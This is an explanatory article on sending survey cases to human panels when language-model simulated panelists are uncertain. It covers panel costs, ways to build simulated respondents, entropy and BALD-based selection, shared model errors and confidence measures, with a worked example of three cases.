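# Sending cases back to human panels when simulated panelists are unsure

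## Human panels, simulated panelists and the loop between them

Routing by uncertainty combines real survey respondents with simulated ones. A language model predicts how members of the public would answer many questions. Researchers then put some of those questions to real people, mainly the ones where the prediction looks unreliable, and keep the model's answers for the rest. The method suits questions that have no answer key, such as whether a chatbot should help a terminally ill user compare countries' laws on assisted dying. For these questions, a developer or pollster wants to know how people would judge, and people's time costs money. A *case* is one such question, or one pair of candidate AI responses to choose between.

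### What a human panel is for

A human panel is a group of people who represent a population and give judgments repeatedly, so a pollster doesn't have to find new people for every survey. The polling organization Pew Research Center has run one, the American Trends Panel, since 2014. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*, it has roughly 10,000 US adults, and nobody can volunteer. Pew mails letters to a random sample of home addresses, asks the adult in each household with the next birthday to take a survey, and then invites that person to join. Some groups still answer less often than others, so Pew weights the results. If a group makes up 12% of the population but only 8% of the respondents, each respondent from that group counts as one and a half people.

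Panels that judge AI behaviour serve two purposes. The first is training. People choose between two responses, and a developer trains a model on their choices so that it learns what people prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of this kind, includes 2,582 prompts each judged by at least ten people. Developers can also train on principles. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a model, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the model trained on those rules showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set.

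The other purpose is to find out what the public thinks. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts whose ideal answer is a matter of opinion. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI revised parts of the document after studying the disagreements. This was a panel in a looser sense than Pew's. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI lists the resulting selection bias among the study's limits. Still, 685 of the original participants returned for a second study, as Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report in *CoVal*.

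### Why panel time is scarce

Recruitment is the first expense of a human panel. Pew's panel manager, Dorene Asare-Marfo, told Gramlich (2024), in *Q&A*, that Pew moved to a panel because response rates to one-off surveys had collapsed. With a panel, Pew doesn't have to persuade new strangers to take part in each survey. Most panelists respond when sampled. In February 2026, 5,119 of the 5,854 panelists sampled, or 87%, completed a survey on AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a June survey gives almost the same rate, 3,488 of 4,069. But both surveys had a cumulative response rate of 3%, which also counts everyone who ignored the recruitment survey or later dropped out. For each person who completed a survey, Pew had therefore tried to reach about thirty others who did not.

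Panelists take fewer than two surveys a month and receive an average of $11 for each, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A*. The center tells prospective members to expect most surveys to take about 15 minutes, which amounts to less than half an hour a month. At $11 each, paying the February respondents comes to about $56,000, before any spending on recruitment, interviewers or staff. Smaller studies cost less but can still take weeks. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 in the slides *Valid Survey Response Simulations*.

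Surveying the same people more often could burden them, which is partly why Pew often invites only half its panel to a survey. Survey researchers also worry about *panel conditioning*, in which people who answer many surveys may grow more interested in the topics and stop resembling the public they represent. There is little evidence of serious harm. In 2021 Pew found no distortion in its estimates of news habits, partisanship or voting, and only a small rise in voter registration. But that result applies to people who answer a survey or two a month, so it doesn't justify weekly questionnaires.

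Value-laden AI cases strain the supply of human judgments further, because each one requires a person to read several full responses before judging. After cleaning, the CoVal data covered 986 prompts, each judged by an average of 16.7 participants. If all of the roughly 1,000 participants had judged every prompt, the study would have needed nearly a million reviews. It collected under 2% of that. For the second study, Hitzig and colleagues cut the list to 140 prompts.

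### How to make a simulated panelist

A *simulated panelist* is a language model set up to predict the answers of one panel member, or of one kind of person. The *simulator* is the whole system that produces these predictions. Its designers have to decide what to tell the model about the person.

The simplest way to simulate a panelist is to put a profile of a person (age, gender, education and so on) in the prompt and ask the model how someone like that would respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes this as a common approach, along with a related one that puts an archive of the person's earlier survey answers in the prompt. Past answers carry information that a profile lacks, since two people of the same age and schooling can give very different answers. For *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the researchers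 used data from a national panel of 2,058 people. They copied one person's answers to a psychological questionnaire into the prompt word for word, rather than reducing them to a trait score, and then had the model fill in a different questionnaire as that person. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses answers that members of the Dutch LISS panel gave before 2023 in the prompt and the same members' later answers as the test.

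Pew's own experiment combined most of these ingredients. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for its synthetic polls explains that every real panelist got a "digital twin". The twin's prompt contained the panelist's demographic profile, voting record, religious attendance and 71 variables from an earlier political survey. A second model, GPT-5.1, wrote a short "expert reflection" on what these facts might imply about the person. The twin then took the survey one question at a time, with its previous answers added to the prompt to keep it consistent.

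Interviews give a model more information than tick-box answers do. Gligorić cites 2024 work in which Park and colleagues built twins from 1,000 in-depth interviews and used them to replicate individual survey responses. The remaining method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Researchers turn an earlier survey wave into triplets of question, demographic profile and answer, then train the model further on them until its weights reflect the population's patterns. The tuned model can then produce answers for new people from their demographics alone.

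*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can predict which of two chatbot responses a given person prefers. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, answering "prefer A", "neutral" or "prefer B", then watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. The researchers put up to eight of a person's past judgments in the prompt, with or without the spoken reasons, and asked the model for that person's verdict on a new pair. In the setup they recommend, which uses eight judgments and the reasons, accuracy rose from 48% to 58% on harmlessness and from 50% to 56% on helpfulness. Random guessing would score 33%.

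That gain is modest, and the method did not significantly beat a rule that always guesses the person's own most frequent answer. It did capture some individual differences. On the roughly one-fifth of items where an annotator departed from the majority, it predicted that annotator's exact answer more than a third of the time, while any forecast of the majority view would score zero. The study tested four models, all from 2024 or 2025, which limits what one can conclude. The annotators also did not judge the same pairs twice, so it is unclear how consistent they are with themselves and how high a perfect simulator could score.

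### One person's verdict or the panel's share

A simulator can aim at either of two targets. One is a single person's verdict. The other is the *share* of the panel that holds a view. Write yᵢⱼ = 1 if panelist *i* approves of the response in case *j*, and 0 otherwise. The first target is yᵢⱼ itself. The second, for a panel of *n* people whose answers count equally, is the average

θⱼ = (y₁ⱼ + y₂ⱼ + … + yₙⱼ) / n.

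Predicting individual panelists accurately does not guarantee an accurate overall share, or the reverse. Suppose a simulator predicts 80 of 100 panelists correctly. If it wrongly marks ten people as approving and ten as disapproving, its predicted share is exactly right. If all 20 mistakes are disapprovers marked as approving, the share is 20 points too high. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case of the reverse, in which two groups of equal size favour an option at 80% and 20% and a model swaps the two figures. The model's overall share is correct at 50%, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 points.

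In practice, a population share is easier to predict than individual answers, because individual errors partly cancel. In Gligorić's slides on a US dietary survey, the models' error was under 5% for the population's average calorie intake. But women of the same age band, weight and ethnicity ate anything from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, and the models could not tell them apart. The CoVal study shows a similar gap for judgments of AI responses, though it predicted them with a score built from criteria that participants had written, not with simulated people. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's average ordering on about 75% of pairs.

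The choice of target therefore affects how one builds the simulator. Pew Research Center notes that asking a model directly for a group's percentages generally gives more accurate totals than adding up twins' answers. It still built twins so that it could break results down by party, age or race and see where the simulation failed. Training an assistant to suit individual users requires individual verdicts, but group shares are enough for estimating public opinion if the subgroups matter little.

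### The loop, step by step

The hybrid arrangement joins panel and simulator in a cycle.

1. **Simulate.** The simulator predicts an answer for every case, either person by person or as a share.
2. **Score.** Researchers give each case a number that expresses how far they should trust the prediction. They might, for example, run several models and measure how much the predictions differ.
3. **Route.** *Routing* is the decision, case by case, whether to keep the simulated answer or ask people. The panel's limited time goes to the cases with the worst scores, or to those where an answer would help most.
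4. **Replace or correct.** Where a panelist has answered, the real answer overwrites the simulated one. Where only some panelists have answered, or none, researchers can still use the human answers to adjust the rest. If the simulated approval rates run four points too high wherever people have checked them, the simplest adjustment takes four points off elsewhere.
5. **Update.** The new human answers go back into the simulator, as extra material in the prompts or as data for fine-tuning.
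6. **Repeat.** The improved simulator predicts all the cases again, and the next round of human answers goes where the new scores point.

Gligorić proposes using steps 2 and 3 for surveys and concentrating the budget on cases where the model is least confident. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) describes a variant for a planned panel at the German institute GESIS, in which people assess the model's answers between survey waves.

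Step 1 is cheap compared with a real survey, but the cost can still limit its use. Pew Research Center simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 people who took its January 2026 survey because running the model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, for all of them would have cost too much.

### A running example

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 cases, each a chatbot response that a panelist can approve or disapprove of, and wants to know what share of the panel approves of each. The panel has 100 members, who can give 50 answers apiece. That is a plausible load, between the maximum of 20 prompts that OpenAI's participants saw and the 100 answers per task that He and colleagues asked of each annotator. The panel can therefore give 5,000 answers, one-twentieth of the 100,000 needed for every member to judge every case.

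Spread evenly, the budget buys five answers a case, and five people can only produce an approval rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Spent on full panels, it settles 50 cases exactly and leaves 950 to the simulator. (What counts as correct in the example is the verdict that these 100 people would give.)

Three language models each predict the approval rate for every case. Three of the cases are worth following:

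| Case | The chatbot response to judge | Predicted approval, by model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helps a terminally ill user compare countries' laws on assisted dying | 47%, 50%, 53% | 50% |
| B | While managing a firm's email, reports suspected fraud to the police without asking anyone | 20%, 50%, 80% | 50% |
| C | Reminds a lonely user, in every conversation, that it is a machine | 93%, 95%, 97% | 95% |

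Case A concerns an old, divisive issue on which pollsters have decades of data. Case B is new, and the models have little evidence to draw on. The three models' predictions average 50% for both cases, but they nearly agree on A and range over 60 points on B.

If the developer put case C to the whole panel, only 60% would approve, so all three models are wrong by at least 33 points. Errors this large do occur. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of Pew's simulated respondents said China gains more from trade with the United States, 56 points above the real share. The developer sees only the three predictions, which look just like those for a case on which the public actually agrees.

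## A divided public and an unsure simulator

The three models average 50% for both the assisted-dying case (A) and the fraud-reporting case (B), but for different reasons. For A, the models agree on an even split, so they predict *public division*, meaning that people differ over the case however well a researcher knows their views. For B, the models' predictions differ widely, which is a sign of *simulator uncertainty*, meaning that the simulator lacks the information to predict what people would say. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a wide spread in a single model's predicted answers may reflect either disagreement among people or a lack of evidence.

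Human answers can resolve a simulator's uncertainty, but not a real division in the public. If all 100 panelists judge case A, the developer learns that they split about evenly, which the models had already predicted. If they judge case B, the developer learns how people judge a case that the models could not predict.

### Splitting entropy in two

*Entropy* is the standard measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If a panelist approves with probability *p*, the entropy of the answer is

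h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%, because the answer is then certain, and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. At 95% it is 0.29. A developer who ranks cases by the entropy of the averaged prediction would therefore rank A and B as tied for first, with C far behind.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed how to break the tie. *Active learning* is a way of training a model in which the model's current state determines which examples people label next. Write pₘ for the prediction of model *m* and p̄ for the average prediction. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

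h(p̄) = average of h(pₘ) + I.

The average of h(pₘ) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer learned which model to trust. The rest, I, is the *mutual information*, the uncertainty that learning this would remove. It is zero when all the models give the same prediction and grows as their predictions move apart.

For case B, the predictions of 20%, 50% and 80% have entropies of 0.72, 1.00 and 0.72 bits, which average 0.815. Subtracting that from 1.00 leaves 0.185 bits. The same calculation for all three cases, with equal weight on each model, gives:

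| Case | Entropy of the averaged prediction (bits) | Average entropy of each prediction (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.185 |
| C | 0.286 | 0.282 | 0.004 |

Mutual information is symmetric, so *I* also measures how much the developer would learn from one panelist's answer about which model is right. Suppose the developer starts with equal trust in the three models, 33% each. If one panelist approves of the response in case B, Bayes' rule changes those levels of trust to 13%, 33% and 53%. If a panelist approves in case A, they change only to 31%, 33% and 35%. Houlsby and colleagues' rule, *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement* (BALD), picks the example with the largest *I*. It needs only the models' predictions, whereas calculating the same quantity directly would require a model update for every possible answer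 to every candidate question.

BALD ranks a case highest when each model is confident but the models contradict each other. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used the rule to choose galaxies for labelling, calls this "confident disagreement between possible models". Two models predicting 0% and 100% would give the maximum score of 1 bit.

Ranking by entropy alone can waste a lot of panel time. Houlsby and colleagues describe demonstrations in which an entropy rule repeatedly picks examples with inherently noisy answers, because it does not separate that noise from the model's own uncertainty. In the running example, if 50 of the 1,000 cases resemble A, the developer could use all 5,000 human answers on full panels for those 50 cases and confirm predictions that were already right.

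Case C doesn't go to people under either measure, because its entropy is the lowest of the three and its mutual information is close to zero. Yet the models' average is 35 points too high. Both measures are calculated from the models' predictions, so they can't reveal an error that all the models share.

### Query by committee

BALD descends from *Query by Committee* (1992), in which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained several models, the committee, on the same examples. They then asked for the correct label of a new example that half the committee classed as positive and half as negative.

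They illustrated the benefit with a guessing game. A teacher picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner is told after each guess whether it was too high or too low. Ten random guesses reduce the range of possible numbers to about a sixth of its original length on average. Guessing the midpoint halves the range each time, so ten guesses leave about a thousandth. Each midpoint guess yields one bit, the most that a yes/no answer can provide. A larger committee comes closer to this limit. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved that even with two members, the prediction error falls exponentially as long as each query yields at least a fixed amount of information.

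These results assume that a fixed rule gives every example one correct answer. Public opinion on assisted dying has no such rule, and a committee that votes yes or no would miss the difference between cases A and B. In both cases, one model is below 50%, one is at 50% and one is above, so the votes would be the same. The developer needs the percentages themselves to tell a gap between 47% and 53% from a gap between 20% and 80%.

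The same method works when a case is a pair of chatbot responses. Houlsby and colleagues treat "the first response is better" as a yes/no answer and apply the formula unchanged.

### The panel's share or one person's verdict

Whether case A is worth sending to humans depends on the target. If the developer wants the share of the panel that approves, five randomly chosen panelists would add almost nothing to the models' predictions. The three predictions for A have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, while the approval rate from five panelists would have a standard error of about 22 points. For case B, the models' standard deviation is about 24 points, so five answers are roughly as informative as the models, and combining the two would reduce the expected error to about 16 points. This assumes that the spread between the models reflects how wrong they are likely to be, which is false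 for case C.

Now suppose the developer is adapting an assistant to one panelist and wants her own verdict on case A. The models give her a 50% chance of voting either way, so asking her provides one full bit of information about her vote, as it would in case B. The developer would still learn almost nothing about how the other 99 people would vote.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, work with individual verdicts of this kind. They use a model to predict which of two responses a person with a given profile prefers, and several *reference models* to estimate how wrong that prediction is likely to be. If the first model gives probability *p* and the reference models average μ, the expected squared error is

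μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p² = μ(1 − μ) + (μ − p)².

The term μ(1 − μ) is the uncertainty about the person's answer that remains even if μ is exactly right, and (μ − p)² is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the references. The formula gives 0.25 for A and B, where *p* and μ are both 50%, and about 0.05 for C, where both are 95%. Ding and colleagues rank questions partly by this score, so they would treat A and B as equally worth asking. That is sensible for their purpose, because in either case a real answer replaces a 50/50 guess about that person.

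But asking a person helps only if she has a verdict to give. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that someone can hold conflicting priorities. One example is a runaway trolley that will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. Someone can also be indifferent, for example between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag. If a survey forces such a person to choose, she may answer arbitrarily, and the developer will record a preference she does not have. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, which used BALD to pick the questions, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. A panelist who values both personal choice and the protection of vulnerable people might well report indecision in case A.

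### Evidence from labelling tasks

Researchers met the same problem when they paid people to label text for hate speech or offensive language. The traditional approach is to treat disagreement between labellers as error. *Re-Active Learning*, for instance, weighs the value of relabelling an old example against that of labelling a new one because "all annotators make mistakes". This works when a correct label exists, but in a value-laden case, a second opinion that differs from the first doesn't correct it.

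Disagreement is also uneven in real labelling data. In *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing*, Brew and colleagues (2010) found that annotators agreed strongly on many examples and disagreed completely on others. The study separated the annotators' uncertainty from the classifier's, which is the same distinction as that between a divided public and an unsure simulator.

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, show what happens when researchers ignore that distinction. They trained a small language model on three datasets with many labellers and compared random selection of texts with selection by entropy. One dataset contains tweets that a few people each had labelled for moral content. On that dataset, selecting by entropy at first made the model worse at predicting individual annotators. The rule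 kept requesting more labels for tweets that were already in the training set, in order to lower their entropy, but the labellers simply disagreed about those tweets. This is the same trap that a developer would fall into by ranking case A first.

The study's main idea is to choose the annotator as well as the text. One strategy picks the person who has most often given the rarer label. Another picks the person whose past texts differ most from the new one. The benefit depended on how many people were available for each text. In a dataset of 990 chatbot conversations judged for safety by 172 people, with about 73 judgments per conversation, choosing annotators cut the number of labels by up to about 40%. The resulting model matched or beat one trained on all the labels on most measures. In the other two datasets, which had three or four labels per text, choosing annotators offered little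 advantage over active learning that collects every available label. A developer with a standing panel of 100 is closer to the situation in the chatbot dataset, since every member could in principle judge every case.

Choosing dissenters skews the data when the goal is to match how the panel splits. As training went on, the strategies that sought out minority views produced labels that were more divided than those of the full set of annotators. The labels were most divided under the strategy that picked the person least similar to the other annotators. By the end, the level of division matched the real one in only 17% of the conversations in its training data, compared with 64% with random selection. A developer who did the same would give minorities more weight but would overstate how divided the public is.

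*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) gives its model a separate output, or *head*, for each annotator. It was tested on 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labeled by the same six people, and on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each with at least three labels from a pool of 18 annotators. Variation between the heads tracked the annotators' disagreement much better than the uncertainty of a single-output model did. To choose the next label, pooling all the heads and picking the text with the highest group entropy generally worked well on both datasets, while picking the single most uncertain annotator worked well only on the Gab posts. With one of the methods tested, the model needed only about 30% of the labels to reach 94% of the score it achieved with all of them.

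Each head in this system stands for a person, so disagreement between heads is a prediction that the public is divided. The three models in the running example all estimate the same share, and disagreement between them is a sign of simulator uncertainty. These are easy to confuse in practice. If half of a simulator's 100 panelists approve, it has predicted a divided public. To find out whether that prediction is uncertain, the developer has to compare it with one from another simulator, or from the same simulator with different settings.

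*Which Examples Should Be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, 2023) addresses how to choose which examples need several labels because people differ over them, and which need only one. According to van der Meer and colleagues, the paper's method aligns the model's uncertainty with the annotators'. The aim is a model that is exactly as unsure as people are divided. By that standard, case A needs no more answers, since a 50% prediction matches an evenly split panel. Case C does need more, because the models predict near-agreement and the panel is split 60 to 40, but the developer would have to collect some answers to discover this. Wang and Plank report that the method beat training on randomly chosen examples.

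All the active-learning results in this section come from simulations of the selection process, in which researchers already had all the labels and revealed them gradually. None of the studies therefore had to deal with panelists who were tired, unavailable or inconsistent.

### Can the two be separated in a language model?

Statisticians call uncertainty *aleatoric* if it is irreducible and *epistemic* if it comes from missing knowledge. Several researchers argue that this division fails for large language models. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) concludes that sorting every uncertainty into one of the two kinds leads to conflicting answers, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the scheme "too crude".

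In practice, the usual measures mix disagreement among the public with the model's own uncertainty. Researchers often ask a model the same question many times and treat variation in its answers as a sign of missing knowledge, but the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this variation has both sources. Calculating the mutual information exactly for a single large model would mean covering every plausible setting of its parameters, which is infeasible according to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026). Comparing three models is a rough substitute.

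*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a 2025 proof about measures that compare repeated answers from one model and measures that compare several models. Both are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from the question itself. On ambiguous questions, their ability to predict errors fell nearly to chance. Some researchers avoid the problem by using carefully written factual questions and treating any remaining ambiguity as negligible, as *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) does. A developer with value-laden cases can't do that, because those cases are often about questions that divide people.

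One reply is that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty makes sense once a researcher has fixed what to predict and from what information. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. The result is normally a matter of chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. The same uncertainty is therefore aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another.

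Case A works the same way. With only a general profile of each panelist, a simulator may put everyone at 50%. If the developer adds each person's past answers on assisted dying, the simulator might put 50 people at 95% and 50 at 5%. The predicted share is still 50%, so the panel is as divided as before, but the entropy of each person's vote has dropped from 1 bit to 0.29. Some of the uncertainty about each person that had seemed irreducible came from missing information.

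The panel's share is also easier to handle than an ambiguous factual question. Two models can give different acceptable answers to an ambiguous question, so their disagreement is weak evidence of error. With a percentage as the target, public division is part of the answer, and good models should all predict about 50% for an evenly split panel. Disagreement between stated percentages is therefore a more reasonable signal than disagreement between single answers, although the proof still rules out a general guarantee.

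The argument depends on asking the models for percentages. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, when it repeatedly answered a survey question as an individual, often gave the most probable answer with little or no variation, which a developer could mistake for public agreement. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared asking for single answers with asking for the whole distribution, using questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Single answers gave distributions at a distance of 0.056 to 0.090 from the real answers, where 0 means identical, while asking for the whole distribution gave distances of 0.011 to 0.023.

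Even when models predict percentages, a model may predict 50% either because it has good evidence that people are split or because it has no evidence and 50% is a safe guess. If all three models guessed this way, the mutual information would be close to zero and the case would look like A. To check for this, the developer could, for example, have 25 panelists judge each of ten cases that look like A, which would use 250 answers, or 5% of the budget. If the panel is split evenly on these cases, nearly all the approval rates will fall between 30% and 70%. Several rates near 10% or 90% would mean that the models' 50% predictions came from a lack of evidence.

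## Measuring uncertainty: disagreement, stated confidence and novelty

Step 2 of the loop gives each case a score, which should be high where the simulator is likely to be wrong. Researchers build such scores from the disagreement between several predictions, the confidence a model attaches to its answer, or how unfamiliar a case is. They can also train a second model to predict the simulator's errors. The computing costs little compared with panel time. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) collected 95,200 survey forecasts from fourteen models for $1.27. Checking whether a score picks out the right cases is harder.

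### What makes a score useful

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help decide which cases to send to human panels because every case gets the same score.

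Routing needs a score that ranks wrong predictions ahead of right ones. When each prediction is either right or wrong, the usual measure of this ranking is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction ranks ahead of a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the target is a share, researchers can use a rank correlation, ρ, between the score and the size of the error. It is 1 if both put the cases in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

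Calibration helps the developer decide how many cases to send to human panels. If confidence is calibrated and she keeps only the simulated answers with at least 90% confidence, no more than about one in ten of them should be wrong. If the score ranks cases well but is badly calibrated, she knows only which ones to send first.

Studies of simulated respondents often report average error by model or by topic instead of testing an uncertainty score case by case. Much of the evidence on these signals is therefore indirect.

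### Disagreement between predictions

The simplest method is to ask one model the same question many times and measure how much its answers vary. If 14 of 20 answers are "approve", the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. The method assumes that a model with little evidence will answer inconsistently. But the variation also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random each answer is, and on how divided the model predicts the public to be.

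*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) repeatedly prompted models to answer a security survey as particular experts. Each model's answers varied between runs, different models agreed only moderately, and their answers matched those of the six real experts poorly. Inconsistency and error occurred together, as the method assumes. However, the experts also differed a lot among themselves, which accounts for part of the mismatch.

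Simulated answers can also vary too little. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used GPT-4.1 to simulate each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, giving it the person's profile and earlier answers to 258 questions. The researchers published its predictions for 22 questions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have seen the results. The simulated residents agreed with each other much more than real ones did. Of the simulated residents, 85% said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% in the survey, and all of them answered "never" to a question about cycling.

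Bafna and colleagues also ranked the 22 questions by how much the simulated answers varied, and again by how much the real answers varied. The two rankings correlated at only 0.31, whereas rankings from two random halves of the real sample correlated at 0.92. Training the model further on an earlier wave raised the correlation between the simulated and real rankings to 0.44. So if 95 of 100 simulated panelists approve of a response, that is weak evidence that the real panel would approve.

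A second way to produce disagreement is to change the prompt, for example by rewording the question, reordering the options or describing the panelist differently. A sound prediction shouldn't depend on these choices, but simulated panelists' answers often do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite earlier work in which models' survey answers depended strongly on the order and labels of the options. If two prompts give approval rates that differ by 20 points, at least one rate must be wrong by 10 points or more.

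The prompts should be equally good, or the comparison will mostly show which one is weaker. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, prompt content affected accuracy more than the choice between GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Predictions came closer to the real distribution of answers when the prompt included relevant past answers as well as background facts. A developer who compares prompts with and without past answers will see large gaps, even where the better prompt is accurate.

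### Why several models can share an error

Comparing several models is a stronger test, because samples from one model all come from the same trained weights and repeat whatever it has learned wrongly. How much the comparison reveals follows from an identity. If pₘ is model *m*'s predicted share, p̄ is the average prediction and θ is the real share, then

average of (pₘ − θ)² = (p̄ − θ)² + average of (pₘ − p̄)².

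The left side is the average squared error of the individual models, which equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the spread between them. The developer can calculate only the spread, because the other terms depend on θ, the share she is trying to estimate. Disagreement between the models therefore gives her a minimum for their average squared error, but she can't calculate the error they have in common.

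In the fraud-reporting case (B), the spread is 600 squared points, so the individual models are typically off by at least 24 points. In case C, where a chatbot keeps reminding a lonely user that it is a machine, the spread is under 3 squared points. The models' average is off by 35 points, or 1,225 squared points, but the spread doesn't measure any of that error.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, compared three older models with real answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Respondents had rated the Democratic Party from 0 to 100:

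| Respondents | Real average | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Falcon-40B | Average of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 | 55.1 | 76.5 |
| Independents | 42.2 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 39.3 | 51.5 |
| Republicans | 21.7 | 19.0 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 25.6 |

All three models put the groups in the right order, but individual predictions were up to 18 points off. Tigre and Souto's check for agreement between models compares only the order of the groups, so the models passed it perfectly, although the researchers note that three groups are too few for a meaningful test. The predicted levels differ most for Democrats, where the individual errors are also largest. But the average of the three predictions is only 3 points off for Democrats, because two models are too high and one is too low. It is 9 points off for independents, where the models agree more closely. A developer who used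 the average as her prediction and sent the group with the most disagreement to people first would therefore have chosen the wrong group.

Models tend to share errors because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. They also react to the same cues in a question. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes a simulation of shoppers in which the model read a product description and repeated its selling points, even where the real respondent had rejected them. Something similar could explain case C. All three models might predict approval because a chatbot that discloses it is a machine sounds honest, while panelists might think about how it would feel to hear this in every conversation.

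If the models' errors were independent, averaging several models would cancel many of them. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that combining models did not improve its simulated polls. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

Tigre and Souto conclude that checks without human answers can justify abandoning a simulator but are never enough to justify trusting it. For routing, this means that strong disagreement is a good reason to ask people, but agreement is a poor reason to skip asking them.

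### Confidence: token probabilities and stated numbers

Developers can measure a model's confidence in two ways. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the options are "A" for approve and "B" for disapprove, developers can rescale the probabilities of those two letters to add up to 100%. They can also ask the model for a number, such as how sure it is or what percentage of people would approve.

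*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from the model's learned distribution. Stated confidence also depends on how well the model can report its own uncertainty. The evidence is mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement between samples did better than stated confidence. It also finds that which measure does best can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same.

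On opinion questions, a model's stated percentages and its token probabilities can give very different pictures of the same group. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models predict how people in 66 countries and regions would answer the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. For 37% of the questions, the two measures disagreed on the most likely answer. At its most predictable setting, a model gives the answer with the highest token probability, so it often gives an answer that its stated percentages rank lower.

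The stated percentages were much closer to the real spread of opinion than the token probabilities were. The average entropy of the real answers was 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities. The token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options, so a divided public would often look nearly unanimous. But neither method was clearly better at finding the most popular answer.

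Liu and colleagues also tried mixing the two distributions, across six models and three sets of opinion questions. The mixture's top answer matched the model's actual answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone, but the mixture was further from real opinion (a distance of 33.8% rather than 28.8%). It is therefore useful to a researcher who wants to describe what the model will answer, while a developer who wants the panel's share is better served by the stated percentages.

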